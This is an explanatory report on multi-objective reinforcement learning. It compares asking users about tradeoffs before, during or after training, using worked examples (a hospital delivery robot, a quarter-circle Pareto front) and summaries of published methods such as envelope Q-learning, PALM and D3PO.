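# Asking users about tradeoffs during multi-objective reinforcement learning or after it

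## Three points at which a user can be asked about tradeoffs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number called a reward after each action and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. It learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action (or the odds of each action) for every situation. Many practical tasks have more than one measure of success, or objective. The operator of a reservoir wants electricity, irrigation water and flood protection, and a policy that does better on one of these often does worse on another. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate reward for each objective instead of combining them into one number at the outset.

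The user is the person whose preferences determine which policy is deployed. Many papers use the term "decision maker" for this person. Developers can ask the user about tradeoffs before training, during it, or after it has produced a set of policies to choose from.

### Policies with more than one score

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the multi-objective version, which Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, set out in full, the reward is a vector with one number for each objective. The value of a policy π is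 then a vector too:

V(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁ is the reward vector after the first action, r₂ is the reward vector after the second, and E is the average over all chance events. This expected total is the policy's return vector.

Take a delivery robot in a hospital. It gains 1 on the first objective for every delivery and loses 1 on the second for every percentage point of battery it uses. Leave discounting aside, and suppose that the robot could learn four policies, with these average totals per shift:

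| Policy | Deliveries | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 40 | −80 |
| Steady | 22 | −50 |
| Crawl | 10 | −20 |
| Detour | 20 | −60 |

Steady makes more deliveries than Detour on less battery, so a user who cares about deliveries and energy would not pick Detour. One return vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. The vectors that no other vector dominates form the Pareto front. In this example they belong to Sprint, Steady and Crawl, and switching from one of these to another lowers the return on at least one objective.

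Ranking the three requires a utility function, which turns a return vector into one number for how much the user values it. Researchers often assume only that utility is monotonically increasing, meaning that a gain on one objective with no loss on the others never lowers it. A much stronger assumption is that utility is a weighted sum, u(V) = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, where the weights w₁ and w₂ are positive, add up to 1 and express the importance of each objective. A weighted sum reduces the reward vector to a single number at every step, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can optimize it. With other utility functions, adding up the utility of each step's reward generally doesn't give the utility of the total return, so standard algorithms, which rely on rewards adding up, can't be applied in this way.

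### What a weighted sum misses

Let w be the weight on deliveries and 1 − w the weight on energy. Sprint then scores 120w − 80, Crawl 30w − 20 and Steady 72w − 50. Crawl scores highest when w is below 2/3, and Sprint does when w is above it. Steady never scores highest, because it beats Crawl only when w is above about 0.71, where Sprint beats both. If the return vectors are plotted, Steady lies below the straight line between Sprint and Crawl, and a weighted sum can select only policies on the outer, convex part of the front.

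A user may still want Steady. It is the only choice for a ward that needs at least 20 deliveries every shift and at least 45% of the battery left for emergencies. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) gives a similar example of a mine owner who prefers a site with some of each of two minerals, to partly satisfy different clients, even though no set of weights would select that site.

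Choosing between policies at random narrows the gap. If the robot tosses a coin before each shift and runs Sprint on heads and Crawl on tails, it averages 25 deliveries for 50 points of battery, which dominates Steady. In a similar case in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020), choosing between two fixed policies at the start of each episode with probabilities 0.65 and 0.35 gives an average return of (0.9025, −13.225), better on both objectives than a third fixed policy. Learning the convex part of the front is therefore enough when random choice is acceptable and the user cares about averages over many runs. But the ward in the example cares about each shift, and with the coin toss every shift has either too few deliveries or too little battery. Hayes and colleagues express a similar reservation about medicine, where patients would probably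 object to a randomly chosen treatment.

### Before, during or after training

In a priori selection, the user states a preference first, and the developers train one policy to fit it. This needs the least training, but the user must describe a utility function accurately without seeing any policies, and must not change it before deployment. If the user's preferences do change, the developers usually have to train again. *Interactive Reference Point-Based Guided Local Search for the Bi-objective Inventory Routing Problem* (2014) adds the condition that the list of objectives be complete.

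In a posteriori selection, the developers train first and ask the user afterward. They train a set of policies that covers the possible tradeoffs, either the whole front or, if they assume a weighted sum, only its convex part. The user then picks one. The developers need to know very little about the user in advance, except that the user can recognize a good policy among those offered, but the training budget has to cover policies for every kind of user. Developers need not train these policies one at a time. A weight-conditioned policy is a single network that takes the weights as an input, so the user can change the tradeoff by changing the input. Hayes and colleagues describe an early relative of this idea, multi-objective fitted Q-iteration, which adds the weights to the description of the state and learns for all of them in one training process.

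Interactive selection alternates training with questions. A query usually shows the user two policies or outcomes and asks which is better. Each answer rules out some utility functions. A policy that is still best under at least one of the remaining functions is called possibly optimal. The part of the front that the answers have not ruled out is the region of interest, and training can then concentrate there. The method assumes a user who is available during training, can judge policies that may be unfinished, and has some patience. Some users may not have that patience. *Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning* (Speziali, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with limited mobility interviewed in Amsterdam would not interact with a route planner more than a couple of times, and would often just take a satisfactory route.

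If questioning stops before the answers determine the best policy, the developers need a rule for choosing under the remaining uncertainty. One such rule is to minimize maximum regret, which means choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss compared with the best policy. Suppose the hospital's answers fit a weighted sum and put w between 0.5 and 0.7. If the robot runs Crawl, the worst case is w = 0.7, where Crawl scores 1 and Sprint would have scored 4, a loss of 3. If it runs Sprint, the worst case is w = 0.5, with a loss of 15. Steady's worst-case loss is 9. If the robot must commit to one of these policies, the minimax regret is 3 and the choice is Crawl.

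The word "interactive" is used more broadly in the literature than in this report. Zeng's (2025) Delft master's thesis, *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, distinguishes interactive search, where the user's answers steer the search for solutions, from interactive selection, where the computer generates the front and then guides the user through it with a series of questions. Here, interactive selection counts as a posteriori, however many questions it involves, because the answers come too late to reduce training.

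### How the distinction developed

The idea of asking users during the search predates its use in reinforcement learning. According to *Interactive Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization via Learning-to-Rank* (2022), interactive methods were an established subject in multi-criteria decision making, a branch of operations research, decades before researchers first applied evolutionary algorithms to problems with several objectives. Hayes and colleagues trace the first proposal for reinforcement learning to a 2011 article by Peter Vamplew and others.

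The 2013 survey by Roijers and colleagues organized the field around three scenarios. In the "unknown weights" scenario, a city plans its public transport to reduce both travel time and pollution, and the price of pollution credits changes daily. Replanning every day may be infeasible, so the planners compute a set of policies in advance and look up the best one once they know the price. In the "decision support" scenario, nobody can ever specify the weights. For example, a new train line would spoil a beautiful view, and the members of a committee disagree about how much that matters. They inspect the finished set of policies and choose one. In the "known weights" scenario, the user's weights are available at the start and the algorithm returns one policy. This third scenario corresponds to asking a priori, and the other two to asking a posteriori. None of the scenarios involves a user answering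 questions while the agent learns.

Q-steering was an early algorithm that allowed this. The user names a target point, a combination of returns that would be satisfactory. The agent learns several base policies, each of them best for some weighted sum, and switches between them over time so that its average reward moves toward the target. If the hospital set a target of 25 deliveries and 50 points of battery, the robot could run Sprint for one shift, which would make too many deliveries and use too much energy, and then run Crawl for the next, which would put the average exactly on target. *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning* (Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the interactive version, in which a person sees a picture of the front and moves the target during learning. The paper also applied Q-steering to the control of a home battery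 charged by solar panels. Zeng notes that the algorithm can fail to converge to an optimal policy when the user strongly favors one objective over the others, and that it needs a lot of memory, which makes larger problems difficult.

In the same year Roijers, Zintgraf and Nowe (2017) published interactive Thompson sampling, which learns about the user and the environment at the same time. It applies to bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly picks from a fixed set of options. In 2021 Hayes and colleagues added three scenarios to the original three: "interactive decision support", one for preferences that change over time, and one in which the user reviews a chosen policy before it runs. They observed that most methods still asked the user either before or after learning. In 2025 Zeng found that the literature on interactive methods was still very limited.

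### Objectives and tradeoffs are different questions

Designers may not know which objectives matter to a user, such as whether noise in the corridors should count and which rewards would measure it. They also may not know how much of one objective the user would give up for some of another. Hayes and colleagues describe a traffic system whose designers treat pollution as one objective, and a map of the results then shows high pollution around a school. Reweighting total pollution against travel time would not directly address this, so Hayes and colleagues suggest splitting the pollution objective in two, with a separate one for sensitive places.

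Papers on learning from human judgments often combine the two questions, because one answer can carry information about both. If a nurse watches recordings of two shifts and prefers the first, the preference reflects what the nurse noticed and how the nurse weighed it. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, sort earlier work by how it handles this. Some researchers ask for a judgment under weights that the agent supplies, some ask about each objective separately, and some assume that the person applies unknown weights before answering. Their own method lets the person answer that the first recording is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. It treats "incomparable" as evidence that each recording is better on a different objective. From many such comparisons, it estimates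 a reward for each objective, provided the number of objectives is known. The result is a standard multi-objective problem, in which nobody has yet asked the user about the tradeoff.

A priori, interactive and a posteriori selection are ways to choose a tradeoff between objectives. All three take the objectives and the rewards that measure them as given.

### Two opposing worries

One worry about asking after training is that it wastes training time, since the user will deploy only one policy from the set. Hayes and colleagues write that the full front is typically too large and may be impractical to compute, and that much of the effort can go into solutions of very low utility to the user. For example, a ward that would never accept fewer than 20 deliveries gains nothing from the hours spent training Crawl. Speziali and colleagues point out that in route planning, finding even one undominated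 route can take long enough to annoy the user, and a planner that asks afterwards must find all of them first. A long list of alternatives is also not always welcome, and the 2022 paper on learning-to-rank calls a full front a "double-edged sword" for the person who has to choose from it.

However, early answers may be poor. Roijers and colleagues argue that weighing hypothetical tradeoffs can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, give the example of a seriously ill patient who has to say exactly how to weigh side effects against the chance of a cure before seeing any treatment plan. Even a user with clear wishes may not know which weights would fulfil them, since doubling the weight on a power plant's output does not double the output. *Direct Preference-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective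 Optimization with Dueling Bandit* (2023) cites earlier findings that preferences fixed in advance can lead to faulty decisions. Asking during training only partly solves the problem, because the policies shown may be unfinished. Zeng's method searches only among policies about as good as the user's latest pick or better, and Zeng warns that it can get stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though better ones exist. For example, a nurse who sees an early version of Sprint bumping into doors may reject all fast policies, and the robot would then never learn the good version.

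## What each timing costs, in a worked example

How much each worry matters depends on how many policies the developers have to train and how accurately the user answers. The following hypothetical example uses two objectives to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose the best policies lie on a quarter circle. Each policy has an angle a between 0° and 90°, and its return vector is (cos a, sin a). The policy at 0° returns (1, 0), the policy at 45° returns about (0.71, 0.71), and the policy at 90° returns (0, 1). Developers can train a policy for any angle, and each training run produces one policy. Because the arc bulges outward, every policy on it maximizes some weighted sum of the two returns.

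The user's utility is a weighted sum with weights cos t and sin t, where the angle t describes the user's taste. (These weights don't add up to 1, but dividing both by their sum would not change which policy the user prefers.) The utility of policy a is then

u = cos t · cos a + sin t · sin a = cos(t − a)

The highest possible utility is 1, which the user gets from the policy at a = t. With any other policy, the user loses 1 − cos(t − a). The loss is about 0.5% when t and a are 5.6° apart, 6% at 20°, and 29% at 45°. For small gaps, halving the gap divides the loss by four.

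When the user compares policies a and b, they choose the one closer to t, so the answer shows whether t is above or below the midpoint, (a + b)/2. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) analyze the general version, in which the alternatives are points in space and the user prefers whichever is closer to some unknown point. They show that when all the points lie on one line, no method needs fewer questions than binary search, which always asks about the middle of the remaining range.

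### Runs and questions for one user

A user at t = 30° has weights of about 0.63 and 0.37, scaled to add up to 1. If the developers ask before training (a priori), they need one training run. The loss stays below 0.5% if the user puts the first weight between 0.58 and 0.69. If the user says "equal weights", they get the 45° policy and lose 3.4%, and if they say 0.9 and 0.1, they lose 8.4%.

If the developers ask during training, they can proceed like this:

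1. They train the policies at 0° and 90° and ask which is better. The user picks 0°, so t is below 45°.
2. They train the policy at 45°, the new end of the remaining range, and ask the user to compare it with 0°. The user picks 45°, so t is between 22.5° and 45°.
3. They train the policy at 22.5° and ask the user to compare it with 45°. The user picks 22.5°, so t is between 22.5° and 33.75°.
4. They train a policy in the middle of that range, at about 28.1°, and deploy it.

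This takes three answers and five runs. The user at 30° loses 0.05%, and any user who answers correctly loses at most 0.5%. In general, k answers take k + 2 runs and shrink the range to 90°/2ᵏ.

To give the same guarantee a posteriori, the developers need policies no more than 11.25° apart, which makes nine including both ends. For k answers' worth of accuracy, the number is 2ᵏ + 1. (They could save one run by placing eight policies in the middles of eight equal ranges, but the set would then lack the best policy for each single objective.)

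| Answers during training (k) | Runs, asking during training | Runs, learning the front first | Questions with a stored front | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | at most 2 | 7.6% |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | at most 3 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | at most 4 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 6 | 17 | at most 5 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 8 | 65 | at most 7 | 0.008% |

The number of questions hardly depends on the timing. Each comparison rules out about half of the remaining policies, so a user with a stored front of 65 needs at most seven questions, against six during training. The number of training runs differs more, but the gap becomes large only at accuracies that few users would think worth the extra training. Going from k = 3 to k = 6 adds 56 policies to the stored front and reduces the user's loss by at most half a percent. If a loss of 2% is acceptable, the choice is between four runs and five.

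The number of runs can also be lower than k + 2. In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) avoid computing a new policy for each question by mixing an existing policy with a "do nothing" policy that returns zero on every objective. In the quarter-circle example, the developers could describe a robot that runs the 0° policy on 41% of occasions and otherwise stays idle, and ask whether the user prefers this to the 90° policy. The dividing line between the two answers is at 22.5°, and with a share of 67% it moves to 33.75°. These are the same lines as in steps 2 and 3, so the developers could ask every question with only the two end policies and then train one more, for a total of three runs however many answers they collect.

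However, the questions are harder to imagine. The user has to care about averages and compare extreme policies mixed with doing nothing. Shao and colleagues suggest describing each policy by a few typical outcomes and their probabilities. For example, the user might compare a drive to the airport that takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise with a subway ride that always takes an hour. For m objectives, their method needs on the order of m log(m/ε) questions, where ε is the smallest difference in utility that the user notices. It also assumes that the developers know how the environment responds to actions, or have a good model of it.

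### When the first answer is wrong

Now suppose the user at 30° mistakenly picks the 90° policy on the first question. The developers conclude that t is above 45°. The user answers the remaining questions correctly, preferring 45° to 90° and then 45° to 67.5°, which leaves the range from 45° to 56.25°. The developers train and deploy the policy at about 50.6°, and the user loses 6.4%. Further questions of the same kind would move the result toward 45°, where the user still loses 3.4%, but never below it.

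This is a big mistake, since the user's utility is 0.87 for the 0° policy and 0.50 for the 90° policy. Mistakes on close comparisons tend to lose the user little utility. A user at 40° has utilities of 0.77 and 0.64, so they are more likely to answer wrongly, but they would lose only 1.7% by ending at 50.6°.

The developers can check for the mistake without training anything, by asking the user to compare two existing policies, at 0° and 67.5°. The midpoint is 33.75°, so the user at 30° will prefer the 0° policy, which nobody above 45° would do. To repair the mistake, the developers return to the range between 0° and 45°, train the policy at 22.5°, ask again, and train the policy at 28.1°, which brings the total to seven runs. With a stored front, the repair takes only new questions, but the developers have already done nine runs. At k = 6, a wrong first answer adds five runs, for a total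 of 13, against 65 for the stored front. So for a single user, the stored front takes more runs even when the first answer is wrong. The stored front has the advantage when nobody notices the mistake until training is over and the developers can no longer easily start another run.

Jamieson and Nowak compare asking users for preferences to an eye examination, in which the doctor asks whether each lens is better or worse than the last and may repeat a question in case of a bad answer. Repetition works if mistakes are random. If the user misunderstands a question in the same way every time, a method needs other comparisons that bear on the same point, like the one between 0° and 67.5°. Jamieson and Nowak give an algorithm that tolerates such persistent mistakes. With n alternatives in d dimensions, the number of questions rises from about d log n to about d log² n, and the resulting ranking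 is only probably and approximately correct.

A user who changes their mind creates the same need for repair. Hayes and colleagues point out that an agent behaves poorly while it adapts to new preferences, whereas one with a suitable set of policies can switch at once.

### Several users

If the developers serve several users and start afresh for each one, asking during training can take more runs than training the stored front. At k = 3, asking takes five runs per user, so two users need ten runs, more than the nine-policy front takes. At k = 6, asking takes eight runs per user. Eight users need 64 runs, just under the 65 for the stored front, and from the ninth user on the front takes fewer runs.

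Starting afresh for each user is wasteful, though, because everyone needs the policies at 0°, 45° and 90°. If the developers keep every policy they train, then at k = 3 the users share at most five policies and need one final policy each. Even if the users' tastes differ as much as possible, training the whole front takes fewer policies only from the fifth user on. At k = 6, they share at most 33 policies, and the front takes fewer from the 33rd user on. Shao and colleagues reuse policies in a similar way. Their method solves on the order of m² single-objective problems for one user, but only on the order of m³ + n for n users, because it can reuse most of the policies it shows one user to question the next.

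Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* for storing a small set of language models. If developers instead infer each user's weights and fine-tune a model to match, the computation and the work of storing and serving models both grow with the number of users. With a fixed set of models, neither grows. They also note that inferring weights takes preference data from each user, which can be expensive to collect and may be noisy or go out of date.

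### More than two objectives

With more objectives, evenly spaced policies become much more expensive. A common method is to let each weight be a multiple of 1/H and to train one policy for every combination that adds up to 1. This amounts to dividing H identical units among m objectives, and the number of ways to do it is

C(H + m − 1, m − 1)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. Li and Guo (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula to set up their training tasks, with 6 tasks for two objectives and 21 for three, which corresponds to H = 5. *The MOEADr Package* (2018), which describes software for evolutionary optimization, gives the example of 190 weight vectors for three objectives at H = 18.

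| Objectives (m) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies at H = 5 | 6 | 21 | 56 | 252 |
| Policies at H = 8 | 9 | 45 | 165 | 1,287 |

Asking during training should scale better. With m objectives, the developers need to find only m − 1 weights, since the last one follows from the others. If they begin with one policy per objective, and each weight takes three answers at one run per answer, the totals are 5, 9, 13 and 21 runs for two, three, four and six objectives. This is a rough extrapolation from the quarter circle. It agrees with Jamieson and Nowak's finding that the number of well-chosen questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions. That finding holds on average, but they also describe arrangements of n alternatives in two or more dimensions for which any method may need at least n − 1 questions.

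However, the formula overstates how many policies a good stored set needs, because evenly spaced weights don't produce evenly spaced behavior. On the quarter circle, H = 5 puts the policies at about 0°, 14°, 34°, 56°, 76° and 90°. The worst loss is 1.9%, but six policies at equal angles would reduce it to 1.2%. Kim and colleagues found a more striking case with a language model that balances answer quality against safety. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the model gave almost the same answer with equal weights as with all the weight on one objective. Weights of about 0.70 and 0.30 produced a clearly different answer.

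Their algorithm, PALM, therefore starts from a fine grid of weights but trains policies for only some of them. Because the best achievable utility is a convex function of the weights, no policy can score higher at weights halfway between two others than the average of the best scores at those two. If an existing policy comes close enough to this ceiling, the developers can skip training a new one for those weights. With four objectives and a grid of 14,911 weight vectors, PALM trained 11 or 12 policies and kept five. The reduction was this large partly because the grid was so fine, and it was smaller on coarser grids. In one task with two objectives, PALM trained between 6 and 13 policies for a grid of 13. In two other tasks, the researchers applied the weights while the model was generating text, which takes no extra training, and PALM worked out 8 policies for a grid of 25 with two objectives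 and 14 for a grid of 61 with three. Still, the dozen runs with four objectives are no more than the rough estimate of 13 for asking a single user during training. Such reductions aren't guaranteed, because the upper limit Kim and colleagues can prove for the size of the set grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

### The user's time

The run counts don't include waiting time. Suppose each run in the quarter-circle example takes a day. At k = 3, two days pass between the user's first and last answers, and the final policy is ready a day later. At k = 6, the gap between first and last answers is five days. With a stored front, the user answers all the questions in one sitting. Developers with nine computers could prepare the nine-policy front in one day, whereas the interactive procedure takes four because later runs depend on earlier answers. They can save one of those four days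 by training the 45° policy along with the two ends, since they will need it whatever the first answer is.

*Demonstrating the Applicability of PAINT to Computationally Expensive Real-life Multiobjective Optimization* (Hartikainen and Ojalehto, 2011) is a rare comparison of both timings with the same user, an engineer named Kristian Sahlstedt. He had to design a wastewater treatment plant with five objectives, including nitrogen in the outflow, power for aeration and biogas production. The task involved no reinforcement learning, but the demands on the user and the computer have the same structure. One simulation took about 11 seconds, and the computer ran 200 of them to find a design matching each new preference, so Sahlstedt waited more than half an hour every time he stated one.

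For the second attempt, the researchers computed about 200 designs in advance, which took three days on a laptop. They spent another 19 hours building an approximation that filled the gaps between them. Sahlstedt could then explore the tradeoffs with waits of a couple of seconds. He looked at four approximate outcomes and had the computer work out exact designs for two of them, which again took about half an hour each but didn't require him to be present. He spent about an hour in total and called the faster version a definite improvement.

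The preparation used more computing time than it saved, since it took as long as roughly 150 of the slow steps and the user needed only a handful. It was still worthwhile because an hour of an engineer's time costs more than an hour of a laptop's. This example has only one user, who already knew the software, so it doesn't show how much other people mind waiting. But the same reasoning applies wherever training runs take hours or days and the user has other work to do.

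### What the example assumes

The example assumes that every policy is fully trained before the user sees it, so it leaves out the risk that the user misjudges partly trained policies.

It also assumes a weighted sum. Hayes and colleagues note that this is reasonable when the objectives are goods bought and sold at market prices. But a user might reject any policy whose second return is below 0.3 and otherwise want the first return to be as high as possible. This user prefers 90° to 0°, because the 0° policy has a second return of zero, and then prefers 45° to both 90° and 67.5°. These answers match those in the case of the mistake, so they lead to the same policy at 50.6°, with a first return of 0.63. Here the answers are all truthful, and the error comes from the developers' assumption. The user could have picked the 22.5° policy from the nine stored ones. Its first return is 0.92, close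 to 0.95, the highest possible for a policy this user would accept.

Finally, the example assumes that training runs are separate and take equal compute. In practice, one policy can help to train another. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025), which studies different ways of averaging stakeholders' interests, proves that the best policy for one average is a useful starting point for finding the best policy for another. Some methods go further and train one network for all weights. Both approaches build a stored front with less compute than the 2ᵏ + 1 separate runs in the example.

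Separate runs might also fail to reach their targets. *Towards Running Time Analysis of Interactive Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithms* (Lu, Bian and Qian, 2023) studies two algorithms that improve a population of candidate solutions by random changes and selection. NSGA-II is designed to keep the population spread along the front, while R-NSGA-II favors candidates close to a target that the user has named. On a simple problem, where strings of n binary digits trade the number of zeros against the number of ones, R-NSGA-II can be about n times faster, because its population doesn't need to be large enough to hold the whole front. But on a modified version of the problem, it can be exponentially slower than NSGA-II, because candidates whose scores get closer to the target are moving away from the solution that would reach it. Lu and colleagues recommend keeping some diversity in the population,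 which means using some of the computation on solutions that the user doesn't want.

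## Learning the whole front first and asking afterwards

In the worked example, a posteriori selection required one training run for every stored policy. Developers can reduce this training in two ways. They can train a single weight-conditioned policy that covers every tradeoff, as Envelope Q-learning does. Or they can search for the front in an order that shows how much they may still be missing, and stop when that amount is small enough, as the IPRO algorithm does.

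### One network for all weights

*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) introduced envelope Q-learning. It extends Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent estimates a Q-value for each action in each state. The Q-value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards. In envelope Q-learning, a neural network takes the state and the weights as input and outputs a vector for each action, with one Q-value per objective. The weighted sum of this vector is the action's utility.

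Training repeats four steps:

1. At the start of an episode, the program draws random weights. The agent usually takes the action with the highest utility under those weights and sometimes takes a random one.
2. The program stores every step the agent takes, as a record of the state, the action, the reward vector and the next state. It doesn't store the weights.
3. For each update, the program draws a batch of stored steps and a new batch of weights, and pairs every step with every set of weights.
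4. For each pair, it computes a target and adjusts the network's estimate toward it. The target is the reward vector from the stored step plus the discounted Q-values of the best continuation.

Step 3 reuses experience gathered under one set of weights to train for others. This works because the weights affect which actions the agent chooses but not how the environment responds. If the hospital robot takes a steep ramp while training for speed, the record of how much battery this used is just as valid when it trains to save energy.

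Step 4 contains a second kind of reuse. In symbols, with w now standing for the whole set of weights, the target is

y = r + γ Q(s′, a\*, w\*)

where s′ is the next state, and a\* and w\* are the action and the weights, out of all those in the batch, for which w · Q(s′, a\*, w\*) is highest. The network can therefore borrow a plan that it learned under different weights. Suppose the robot is training with a weight of 0.7 on deliveries, and the best plan it has found for that weight is Crawl, with a utility of 1. While training with a weight of 0.9, it has already learned Sprint. At 0.7 Sprint is worth 4, so the update uses Sprint's return vector. An older method, scalarized Q-learning, considers only plans learned for the same weights and would have to find Sprint again.

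Yang and colleagues prove that each exact round of updates multiplies the largest error in utility by γ or less, so the estimates approach the best possible utility for every set of weights. The proof assumes that utility is a weighted sum of the objectives, so the method finds only the convex part of the front and would miss Steady.

One test used a tree with six levels of branches and 64 fruits at the ends. Each fruit contained different amounts of six nutrients and was the best choice for some set of weights. The researchers scored coverage from 0 to 1, combining the share of the agent's solutions that were optimal with the share of optimal solutions that it found. Envelope Q-learning scored 0.99 and scalarized Q-learning 0.91. Both did worse on a tree with seven levels and 128 fruits. In a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. with five objectives, envelope Q-learning had an average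 utility of 321 and scalarized Q-learning 163.

### Inferring the weights after training

Yang and colleagues also tested a case in which nobody states the weights and the agent has to infer them from rewards. They stopped training the network and searched only for the best weights to feed into it. The program starts with a guess, draws weights at random from around it, and runs an episode with each draw. It receives each episode's reward as a single number, the weighted sum under the hidden weights. It then moves the guess toward the draws that earned more.

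In six versions of the fruit task, only one nutrient counted. After 15 episodes, the program put a weight of 0.96 on protein when only protein counted, and 0.75 on vitamins when only vitamins did. The results for Super Mario Bros. were weaker, even though the program had 100 episodes. It put 0.70 on coins when only coins counted. But when only time counted, it put 0.22 on time and 0.25 on staying alive, and when only defeating enemies counted, it put 0.23 on enemies and 0.39 on coins. In these two of the five variants, the largest weight is on the wrong objective, though Yang and colleagues describe the match as good. The agent may still have played well, since the program looks for the weights that earn the most reward.

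No person supplied the rewards in this phase. An exact number after every episode gives much more information than the answer to a comparison, and a real user would have to rate 15 or 100 episodes on a consistent scale. Developers who also record the reward vectors could use fewer ratings. In the fruit task, six exact ratings of sufficiently different fruits would give six linear equations, enough to solve for the six weights. Developers could also ask for comparisons, as in the worked example, because the trained network can produce any policy they want to show. Li and Guo later compared envelope Q-learning, under the name MORL-Adaptation, with their own interactive method.

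### What an unwanted tradeoff costs

A weight-conditioned policy replaces the 65 runs for the most accurate front in the worked example with one run, compared with eight for asking during training. However, these runs are no longer the same size. Tradeoffs that nobody wants don't need separate runs, but they still use some of the training data and network capacity. If the program draws the hospital robot's weight on deliveries evenly between 0 and 1, two thirds of the draws call for Crawl. Those episodes help a ward that would never use Crawl only to the extent that they also teach the robot something about Sprint.

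This sharing can cost very little. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PCHC*, trained a humanoid robot to get up after a fall, with one objective for saving energy and another for withstanding pushes. They ran the same policy with five settings of the weights in 1,000 simulated environments:

| Weight on saving energy | Average energy use (joules) | Still standing after strong pushes |
|---|---|---|
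| 1.00 | 463 | 62% |
| 0.75 | 481 | 68% |
| 0.50 | 518 | 76% |
| 0.25 | 583 | 92% |
| 0 | 666 | 97% |

An earlier controller with fixed reward weights used 550 joules and stayed up 69% of the time, so the policy with equal weights was better on both measures. The researchers also trained separate policies for particular weights, and these performed about as well as the single policy at the same weights. Li and colleagues trained each policy for 12,000 iterations, so learning the whole range of tradeoffs apparently took no more training than learning one fixed tradeoff. The extreme settings changed a real robot's behavior in the same directions. But this is a favorable case, with only two objectives and a network designed for them. The network blends the outputs of five smaller networks in proportions that depend on the weights.

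Sharing one agent across tradeoffs lowered utility more in a game where teams fight for territory, one of three tested in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared a weight-conditioned agent with one trained on a single fixed reward. Averaged over random weights, the fixed agent's utility was 2.31 and the weight-conditioned agent's was 1.69, so a typical user would have been better off with the agent that ignored their weights. A third agent, trained under random weights it couldn't see, reached 1.65, which suggests that the loss came from training for many tradeoffs at once and had little to do with the extra input. In the other two games, Snake and Tetris, the fixed and weight-conditioned agents had similar average utilities.

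*COLA* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that current methods need large amounts of data mainly because they don't share enough knowledge between preferences and because updates for different preferences conflict.

### How much of the front the networks cover

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write in *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization* that agents trained with earlier methods often cover only a few Pareto-optimal solutions and don't give the user precise control. In tests with up to six objectives, their weight-conditioned method followed preferences significantly better than existing methods and produced more diverse solutions.

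A later comparison was less favorable. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) tested that method, which they call PreCo, against their own, D3PO. They measured coverage by hypervolume, the size of the region of possible returns that the policies found dominate. On a simulated four-legged robot with two objectives, D3PO reached 2.88 (in units of 100,000), and PreCo, the best of the other methods, reached 1.17. On a two-objective humanoid, the figures were 4.03 and 1.98. The gap was much smaller on a simpler hopping robot, at 1.35 and 1.19. On a task with nine objectives, PreCo didn't finish within the five-day limit. All methods had the same number of steps in the environment, but the researchers were testing their own method against competitors.

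Ambadkar and colleagues give two reasons why weight-conditioned policies miss parts of the front. The first is that gains on one objective can cancel losses on another. After each action, the agent estimates how much better or worse the result was than expected on each objective. If an action was good for speed and equally bad for energy, the weighted sum at equal weights is zero and the agent learns nothing from it. Ambadkar and colleagues find that adding up the objectives this early removes 60–65% of the total size of the learning signal. This figure probably overstates the harm, because an action that helps one objective as much as it hurts the other is neutral at equal weights. D3PO instead computes a separate update for each objective, limits its size, and only then applies the weights.

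The second reason is collapse, in which the network behaves nearly the same way whatever the weights. Three of the older methods found only one or two Pareto-optimal solutions on the four-legged robot and the humanoid. D3PO discourages collapse during training by comparing two sets of weights and penalizing any difference in behavior that is out of proportion to the difference in weights. Both changes seem to matter, since removing either one made D3PO itself collapse to a single solution on the humanoid. Ambadkar and colleagues also infer collapse from the sparsity of several competitors (the gaps between neighboring solutions), which was 0.00. This evidence is weaker, because D3PO's own sparsity of 0.003 would also round to 0.00.

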